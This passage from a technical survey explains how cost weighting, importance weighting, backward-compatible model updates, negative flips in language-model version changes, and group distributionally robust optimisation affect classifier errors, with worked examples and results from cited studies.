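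A study of robots, *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), fits this pattern. Cost weighting had the largest effect on logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, and the smallest on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Without cost weighting, logistic regression looked reasonable on standard measures but missed 14.9% of the severe failures, each of which counted as five times as bad as a deviation from the path. With weighting, it caught more of them but raised more false alarms about minor events.

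### Class weights fade in large networks

Another problem is that the weights may stop affecting the answers of large networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) studies importance weighting, the practice of multiplying each example's loss by a chosen number. A simple model has to get some training examples wrong, and the weights determine which ones, but a large network can avoid this trade-off by classifying every training example correctly.

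Byrd and Lipton drew on a theorem about linear classifiers. If a line can separate the two classes, the parameters keep growing, as they do in overconfident image classifiers, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. The boundary then moves towards the line with the widest gap on either side. That line depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted.

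To see whether real networks behave similarly, they trained one on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The class weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs early in training, but there was no clear relationship by the end. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same answer, while networks with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine networks for each weighting, which makes agreement somewhat more likely, but the class weights clearly mattered little.

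The same thing happened when they mislabelled 5% of the training images, and when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise paraphrases. Weight decay (L2 regularisation) and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, preserved some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class, instead of reducing their weight, did change the answers.

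Developers often stop training long before the effect of the importance weights fades. BERT typically trains for three or four epochs on a new task, while the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 to settle. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes later theory in which the weights can affect the model when training is finite. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed that theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, starting from gradient descent's tendency to favour wide margins between classes.

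These findings concern a later stage of training than those of Autor and colleagues, whose best results came within the first ten epochs and whose X-ray network used batch normalisation. The weights can reduce what the network learns early in training, and much later they may no longer produce the cautious answers they were meant to produce. A developer who relies on them to keep the alarm threshold at 1% could end up with a network that flags a condition only when it estimates the probability at more than 50%.

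Giving each training example its own weight has also had little success. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) bases the cost of an error on how strongly annotators agreed on the label. If ten annotators all call a comment toxic, an error costs about seven times as much as when they split six to four. One model was wrong on 5.3% of a large set of online comments but incurred only 1.8% of the total possible cost, because most of its errors were on disputed comments. Training with these costs gave mixed benefits or none on text, images and health records. Kang and Mussmann cite the fading effect of weights described by Byrd and Lipton as a possible reason.

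### What later adjustment cannot repair

An adjustment made after training can use only what the network has learned. With two labels, such an adjustment never changes the order in which the network ranks the X-rays. If a patient with pneumonia gets a probability of 0.002 and a hundred healthy patients get 0.008, any threshold that catches the patient with pneumonia also flags the hundred healthy ones. Autor and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 512 by 512 in the code they adapted. If a sign of disease disappears at that size, neither weighting nor adjustment can recover it.

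Building the user's aim into a model can sometimes improve the ranking. In *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, Fraiman and Fraiman (2026) consider a bank that can review only a limited number of clients and wants to find as many future defaulters as possible. They resampled Taiwanese credit card records so that between 0.5% and 5% of clients defaulted. In one test, most of the benefit came from changing the threshold alone. With 10,000 clients, 200 future defaulters and room for 600 reviews, an ordinary random forest would find fewer than one defaulter with the default threshold and about 60 with a suitable one.

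They also tuned the classifiers themselves to suit the bank's aim. A nearest-neighbour classifier judges each client by the most similar past clients. At every default rate they tried, they found more defaulters by choosing the number of neighbours to suit that aim than by choosing it for accuracy and adjusting the threshold afterwards. A support vector machine also improved in most settings when they selected the training examples that define its boundary to suit that aim.

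This is evidence against a general rule of keeping the user's objective out of training. It doesn't contradict the X-ray result, because neither method puts class weights into the loss of a deep network. The nearest-neighbour classifier's baseline was also easier to beat because it was tuned for accuracy, whereas Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with a network trained on cross-entropy, which rewards good probabilities.

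Adjusting the outputs later also depends on how well the network is calibrated for low probabilities. If an overconfident network outputs 0.001 for X-rays that show pneumonia 2% of the time, the adjusted output is 0.09, and the system fails to flag X-rays that a doctor should flag. Temperature scaling may correct this, but it needs held-out examples of the disease. At the training set's frequency, the validation set of about 9,100 X-rays would contain only about 27 cases.

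*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows how scarce data can undermine decisions that depend on a low risk threshold. In an environmental monitoring task, a missed event had 100 times the cost of a human review, so review was worthwhile when the risk of a miss was above 1%. A separate model, trained on 1,195 examples to predict the classifier's errors, ranked them slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did. But using this model resulted in a cost of 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on the classifier's confidence, and sent 44% of days for review instead of 31%.

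## Better models that fail on examples the old model got right

When a developer replaces a classifier with one that is better on average, the new one usually gets some examples wrong that the old one got right. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens across five sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, on the MultiNLI sentence-pair test. The largest was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, but on at least 4% of the examples it was less likely to be right.

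### Separating real losses from chance

The obvious way to find these examples is to train one model of each size and list the ones that only the smaller model gets right. For the two largest sizes, Base and Large, only Base is right on 4.5% of the examples and only Large is right on 7%, so Large's accuracy is 2.5 points higher.

But fine-tuning Base again with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples, changes about 8% of its predictions while moving accuracy by only 0.1 points. If about half of those changes are for the worse, the second run would fail on about 4% of the examples that the first got right, so the 4.5% could be almost entirely due to chance.

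Zhong and colleagues therefore trained 50 models of each size. They pretrained ten on general text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of them five times on the task. For each example, they calculated the share of models of each size that got it right. To estimate how much chance remained, they also split the models into two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. These groups differ only by chance. For any size of drop d,

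share of examples that truly get worse ≥ share that drop by at least d from small to large − share that drop by at least d between the mixed groups.

This holds on average because, if the large model is really at least as good on an example, a drop of d is at least as likely between the mixed groups as between the two sizes. The calculation therefore subtracts at least as many examples as there are false alarms. With d set at 40 points, 4.22% of the examples dropped from the smallest size to the largest, and 0.35% dropped between the mixed groups. The difference is 3.87%, which is rounded to "at least 4%". This calculation merges the five fine-tunings of each pretrained model, which aren't independent. Treating all 50 models as independent gives 6%.

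A larger model could also look worse because the labels are wrong. The first author checked for wrong labels on MNLI and two other tasks, judging sentiment (SST-2) and spotting duplicate questions (QQP). The check compared the most extreme cases, which the smallest model nearly always got right and the largest nearly always got wrong, with other examples. The first author was not shown which group each example came from.

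| Task | Label correct, extreme losses | Label correct, other examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66% | 86% |
| SST-2 | 55% | 88% |
| QQP | 60% | 87% |

The remaining labels were wrong, disputable or unclear. Bad labels therefore explain some of the failures but not most. The paper reports no pattern in the correctly labelled examples, which makes it hard for a developer to warn users about them.

### When users have learned where to trust a system

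Someone who has used a system for a while knows roughly where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to rely on it for elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients. The software now makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but the doctor no longer checks for errors on elderly patients.

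Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game in which participants decided whether objects were defective, with advice that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Participants could instead get the correct answer another way, but earned nothing for it. Always accepting the advice would also have earned nothing on average, so to make money, participants had to learn where it failed, for instance on blue squares.

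After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update made the advice 85% accurate. For one group, the update only removed errors, so the advice might now fail just on small blue squares. For another, it also introduced errors on objects where the advice had been right. The first group did better after the update, but the second did worse than people who kept the less accurate version.

The payoffs explain much of this result. A participant who knew when to accept the advice would average 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, that is a gain of 15 cents, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single piece of wrong advice. The harm was also partly temporary, because performance stabilized once people had learned the new pattern. With milder penalties or more time, participants could have earned more with the more accurate version, but people whose software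 changes often would have to keep relearning.

### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an example a negative flip if the old model classifies it correctly and the new one doesn't. A positive flip is the reverse. As shares of all examples, they are related by

new error rate = old error rate + negative flips − positive flips.

When a new model replaces an old one, the change in the error rate is the share of examples that only the old model got right (negative flips) minus the share that only the new model got right (positive flips). Two 152-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet from different random starting points were both 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If those disagreements were evenly split between the two kinds of flip, replacing one model with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images and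 no change in accuracy.

Training on cross-entropy alone does nothing to prevent negative flips, because the loss doesn't depend on the old model's answers. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty equal to λ times the cross-entropy on every example the old model got right, which gives those examples a weight of 1 + λ. With logistic regression on three data sets, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and negative flips than imitating the old model's probabilities.

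Yan and colleagues found the opposite in deep networks. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet a second time, the same extra weight reduced negative flips only from 6.44% to 5.72%, while imitation worked much better. The quality of the old models may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' old classifiers were trained on only 200 examples, so their probabilities were not worth copying. The extra weight may also have little effect in a deep network because, as Byrd and Lipton found, example weights matter less once a network fits all its training examples.

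#### Imitating the old model

Yan and colleagues' preferred method, focal distillation, adds a penalty for changing the scores. For one example, the loss is

−ln p + λ(α + βr) × ½ Σₖ (zₖ − zₖ,old)².

Here p is the new model's probability for the correct label, and zₖ and zₖ,old are the new and old models' scores for label k. The value of r is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With their settings of λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 5, the loss penalizes a change in the scores six times as heavily on examples the old model got right as on those it got wrong.

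Suppose the old model correctly labelled the earlier photo as a chicken, with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. If the new model raises the chicken score to 3.2, the cross-entropy falls by 0.22, but the penalty is 6 × ½ × 1² = 3. The method therefore discourages even changes that make a correct answer more confident. If the old model had been wrong, the penalty for the same change in scores would have been only 0.5.

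The table gives results on ImageNet. The old model is always an 18-layer ResNet, and the positive flips follow from the equation above.

| New model | Training | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | ordinary | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Same design | focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ordinary | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | focal distillation | 26.5% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
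| ResNet, 50 layers, with more data | ordinary | 23.8% | 3.6% | 15.1% |
| ResNet, 50 layers, with more data | focal distillation | 27.9% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Focal distillation prevented many negative flips, but also positive ones. How much accuracy it loses depends on how much better the new model would otherwise be. For the 50-layer network without extra data, the method is worthwhile if a new error is at least 1.35 times as bad for the user as one the old model also made. With extra data, a new error has to be about 4.7 times as bad, because the method then raises the error rate by 4.1 points to reduce negative flips by 1.1 points.

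Penalising changes only where the old model was right (α = 0, β = 1) worked poorly. It produced negative flips on 5.25% of the examples, compared with 3.90% when the new model imitated the old one equally on every example. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the training examples to reproduce it on new examples.

Ensembles avoided the loss of accuracy. When Yan and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 networks for both the old and the new system, negative flips fell to 1.7% and the error rate to 26%, but running the system required 16 times as much computation. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into one reduced negative flips as effectively as an ensemble did, without the extra computation.

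### Updates to language models

Negative flips also occur when developers update language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from grade-school mathematics. Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered that she earns $7,425 a week. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which counts the weekday classes for only one day.

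*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tests successive models, using the same instructions, on grading how relevant a passage is to a search query. It counts the cases where the old model's grade matched a human's but the new model's did not.

| Update | Change in exact agreement, two test sets | Correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|
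| Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 3.5 | +7.3 and +3.1 points | 5.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3.7 to 3.8 | +1.6 and −0.4 points | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | −20.2 and −21.6 points | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe the losses as percentages of the older model's correct grades, but the figures match the changes in agreement only if they are percentages of all grades. If so, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the examples its predecessor had graded correctly. The instructions also mattered. When the models first had to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions, the same update raised agreement on both test sets, with a loss of 11.5%.

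Some of the smaller losses could be noise. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs three times and found that average agreement barely changed, but Zhong and colleagues' results show that many individual answers can change while the average stays steady. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times and counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by more than 1.96 standard errors.

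From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with reliably better results on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse results on 12.7%. Llama had more questions with worse results than Cacioli found when shuffling the version labels at random, but Qwen's number was within the range that shuffling produced. Most studies of negative flips compare one answer per version. Between the Llama versions, this method missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable.

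A developer could keep the old model and send it the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested ways to identify these questions in five updates to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for negative flips, which are questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Among MMLU-Pro multiple-choice questions that the old model was known to get right, ranking by the new model's low confidence had an 82% to 85% chance of placing a flip above another question, where guessing would give 50%. A deployed system wouldn't know which questions the old model got right, and without that knowledge the chance fell to between 59% and 63%. Sending the riskiest tenth of questions to the old model produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they discuss, because the old model got some of those questions wrong when the new one would have been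 right.

### Easy questions and repeated attempts

Even without an update, a language model may fail on a question it answered correctly a minute earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every variant six times.

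If c of the six tries are right, the chance that four picked at random are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. One wrong try lowers this chance from 1 to 1/3. Multiplying the chances for the four variants gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

| Model | One try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
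| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models average 86% on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread independently over all its tries, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time. But its errors clustered on a few tasks that it failed repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks a model failed on every try and half from tasks it sometimes got right. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one variant, so success on one task only weakly predicted success on a nearly identical one.

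The scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. People also made some mistakes, answering 91% of the original versions correctly when they worked alone, without tools, and had a single attempt. No one measured how consistently people would answer all four variants.

More consistent answers are not necessarily better. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to GPT-6 Sol and the later GPT-6.1 Sol, asking each question three times. GPT-6 Sol gave both right and wrong answers to 20 questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol to only 11. But GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong all three times on 31 questions, compared with 16 for GPT-6 Sol, so it was more consistent partly because it failed more questions every time.

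## Bird photographs and the accuracy of rare groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the Waterbirds photographs to study how training treats rare kinds of example. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background. The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other species). In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and about 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, list the sizes of the four groups formed by combining bird type and background.

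| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these 4,795 images and wrong on every mismatched one. Waterbirds on land are the rarest group, and misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so training to improve the average puts little weight on them.

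Sagawa and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet to minimize the average loss. Its accuracy on new photographs, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, was 60.0%.

They found similar gaps on two other data sets. On CelebA, the hair-colour task, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On MultiNLI, contradictions often contain words such as "never", so a model can use those words as a shortcut. The rarest group consists of 1,521 sentence pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

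### Minimising the largest group loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model against the least favourable reweighting of the data within a stated limit. In group DRO, the developer defines the groups in advance, and the allowed reweightings are all possible mixes of them. If L_g is the average loss in group g, training looks for the model that minimises

max over g of L_g = max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g,

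where the weights q_g are at least 0 and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the least favourable mix puts all its weight on the group with the largest loss. Each L_g is still an average, so a single bad photograph doesn't determine the objective.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a group at random, then a training example from it.
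2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum.
5. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the model gives the correct label the probabilities below. The first example drawn is a waterbird on land, with a loss of 2.303. Its group's weight is multiplied by exp(0.1 × 2.303), or 1.26, and rises from 0.25 to 0.315. The weights now add up to 1.065, and dividing by that sum gives 0.296 for this group and 0.235 for each of the others. The last column shows what the weights would be after ten examples from every group if the model did not change.

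| Group | Probability of correct label | Loss | Weight after one example | Weight after ten from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.235 | 0.08 |
| Landbird on water | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.235 | 0.12 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.296 | 0.73 |

The average loss over the whole training set would be only 0.077 in this case, because the group with the loss of 2.303 is small. Group DRO instead gives that group almost three quarters of the weight. As the model's loss on that group falls, the other groups' weights can catch up.

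An earlier algorithm trained only on the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. The developer needs group labels for the training examples, but the finished model doesn't use them.

### A network that fits every training example

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It worked only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by using much stronger weight decay or by ending training early.

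| Data and training | Average loss: average accuracy | Average loss: worst group | Group DRO: average accuracy | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
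| CelebA, strong weight decay | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. When the loss is close to zero on every example, the average loss and the largest group loss are also close to zero, so a model that minimises one also minimises the other. The networks fail only on new examples, because a network can memorise 56 photographs without learning to recognise waterbirds in a forest. The effect of weighting examples fades in large networks for a related reason.

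Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting. That matches the results for CelebA and MultiNLI, but their figures for Waterbirds show a gain of 17 points.

With 10,000 times the usual weight decay, no network could fit every Waterbirds training image, so the training objective affected which images a network got wrong. The network trained on the average loss still got 97.6% of the training images right, but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. The group DRO network got 97.5% right in its worst group. Regularisation alone therefore hurts the rare group, because training on the average loss lowers accuracy on that group first. The kind of regularisation also matters. Stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MultiNLI, but stopping after three epochs instead of 20 did.

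Even the regularised network had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 on the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

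#### What the rare group's gain costs

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the user. After a wider search over training settings, the average-loss network scored 97.0% on average and 63.7% in its worst group, while the group DRO network scored 93.5% and 91.4%. In 1,000 photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data, the average-loss network would make about 30 errors and the group DRO network about 65. Only about 12 of those photographs would show waterbirds on land. If that is the average-loss network's worst group, it would get about four of them wrong, and the group DRO network at most one. In that case, group DRO would prevent about three errors in the rarest group and make about 38 more elsewhere.

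The average-loss network is better for a user who expects the same mix of groups and minds all errors equally. Group DRO is better if an error in the rarest group is at least 12 times as bad as any other, or if the mix might change. Its expected accuracy is at least 91.4% on any mix of the four groups, while the average-loss network's could fall to 63.7%. Group DRO with strong weight decay and no size correction is a compromise. Compared with the standard network, it makes only about three and a half extra errors elsewhere for each one it prevents in the rarest group.

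### Whether simple balancing does as well

Developers could also balance the groups by sampling each one equally often. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it was only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO, apparently because the network fitted the rare group at the expense of the others.

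In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) made a more demanding comparison. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. They also added CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, with groups based on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

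| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Sampling every group equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Cutting every group to the size of the smallest | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Cutting the groups to equal size leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, yet it gave the highest accuracy on that data set. Across the four data sets, it also took about an eighth as long per epoch as group DRO. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because the misleading words help a classifier on only a small proportion of the sentence pairs.

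The average loss also did much better on Waterbirds here than the 63.7% in the 2019 comparison, probably because of the wider search over settings. That search used group labels, since Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it. A developer with a limited budget should therefore label the validation set first.

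There is still a theoretical reason to prefer group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, some fixed set of weights produces the same model as group DRO. For other losses, such as those of neural networks, they construct a case in which no fixed weights do. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. The experiments suggest that the choice between group DRO and fixed weights matters on some tasks and makes little difference on others.

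### When badly served users leave

Many developers don't know which groups their users belong to. The maker of a speech recogniser, for example, rarely has a record of each user's accent. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies such services when developers retrain them on data from their current users. People who get poor results tend to leave, so their group has less weight in the average loss at the next retraining.

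In their model, the number of users in each group changes from one round to the next as follows:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users.

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose this share equals 1 minus the error rate, and 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, where departures equal arrivals, and one with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000. The second group then has half the first group's weight in the average loss. If retraining on this mix changes the error rates to 5% and 40%, the groups move towards 20,000 and 2,500 users, and the second group's weight falls towards an eighth of the first's.

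One group can lose accuracy even when the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that a single linear model could fit equally well. Small random differences in accuracy still made one group shrink, and in most runs its accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

#### Protecting groups without knowing who is in them

The remedy requires only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. If a group makes up at least a tenth of the data, we can reweight the data so that only that group counts, without giving any example more than ten times its usual weight. The loss under that reweighting is the group's own loss. A model that does well under every reweighting within the tenfold limit must therefore do well on the group, whichever examples belong to it.

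In practice, this means minimising the average of

max(0, ℓ − η)²,

where ℓ is the loss on one example and η is here a threshold. In the simulation, η was 0.95. An example whose correct label gets a probability above 0.39 then contributes nothing, so with two labels the objective ignores every correct answer and some mild errors. An example at 0.1 contributes 1.8, and one at 0.01 contributes 13.4. With this objective, the shrinking group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

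Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on text completion. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in different proportions. Paid online workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with a model's suggestions, rated the experience from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user groups would change over time. Compared with training on the average loss, their method raised the African-American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, but slightly lowered both for the other group.

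The workers' own dialects did not determine which tweets they typed, so the experiment only imitates the two groups of users. Satisfaction also did not match the loss. Users in the minority group ended up more satisfied than those in the majority, apparently because they valued correct completions of slang words more than those of common words.

The method can't distinguish a badly served group from any other collection of examples with high losses. If a well-served group contains a few very hard cases, training may concentrate on those. Mislabelled examples and ones planted by an attacker can also look like a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it protects might not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

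### Missing and wrong labels

A developer may have group labels for some examples but not others. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) kept the group labels of only 508 Waterbirds images, five of which belonged to the smallest group.

| Training | Accuracy on the smallest group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, all labels | 83% | 92% |
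| Group DRO on the 508 labelled images only | 44% | 81% |
| Average loss, all images | 60% | 87% |
| Hashimoto and colleagues' method, no group labels | 65% | 88% |
| Worst-off DRO, 508 labels | 65% | 89% |

Lokhande and colleagues propose worst-off DRO, which assigns the unlabelled images to groups so as to maximize the group DRO objective, while keeping each group's share of them close to its share of the labelled images. Images with high losses therefore tend to go to small groups with large weights. The method doesn't try to guess anyone's real group, which matters if the groups are based on race or sex and people have chosen not to disclose them.

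The 44% somewhat exaggerates the harm from missing labels, because that network also had only about a tenth of the images to train on. But Worst-off DRO remained 18 points behind group DRO with full labels, and on Waterbirds it did no better than the method that uses no labels. Guessing the groups can work better where privacy is not a concern. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, SSA, which infers groups from a small labelled set and then applies robust training, reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, compared with 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO with full labels.

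Group labels based on an imperfect guess about the shortcut can still improve accuracy in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of sex and added four irrelevant features, such as smiling, for a total of 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the right groups and 37.8% when it minimized the average loss.

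#### When the rare examples are unrepresentative

Fifty-six photographs are too few to reliably represent all waterbirds on land, even if the group labels are correct. Group DRO prepares a model for a different mix of groups, but assumes that the data within each group will be distributed as in training. Jo and colleagues drop that assumption. They train the model to handle a range of possible data, called a hierarchical ambiguity set, in which both the mix of groups and the data within each group can change.

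The method adds a step to the group DRO algorithm. Before computing the loss, it shifts the network's internal representation of the image in the direction that increases the loss, by at most ε/√n_g. This limit is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm then updates the group weights and the network using the higher loss.

Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the rarest group in each dataset between training and testing. In Waterbirds, that group contained only waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and only seabirds, such as gulls, in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

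| Data | Group DRO | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original labels | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds, changed rare group | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, changed rare group | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The hierarchical method helps most when the rare group changes a lot. But on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy still fell by 18 points when the people pictured wore glasses.

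Both methods at first seemed to do better on Waterbirds after the change. This was because the original data label three land species, the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. Correcting these labels reduced group DRO's worst-group error from 9.4% to 5.9%, a larger effect than the hierarchical method had on any version of Waterbirds. Small differences between methods on the original data set are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

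### Equality by making a group worse off

Many other fairness methods aim for equality between groups instead of a good result for the worst-served one. They require a measure such as recall (the share of real cases that a model finds) to be the same in every group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that a model can meet this requirement by levelling down, which means harming the better-served group without helping the other.

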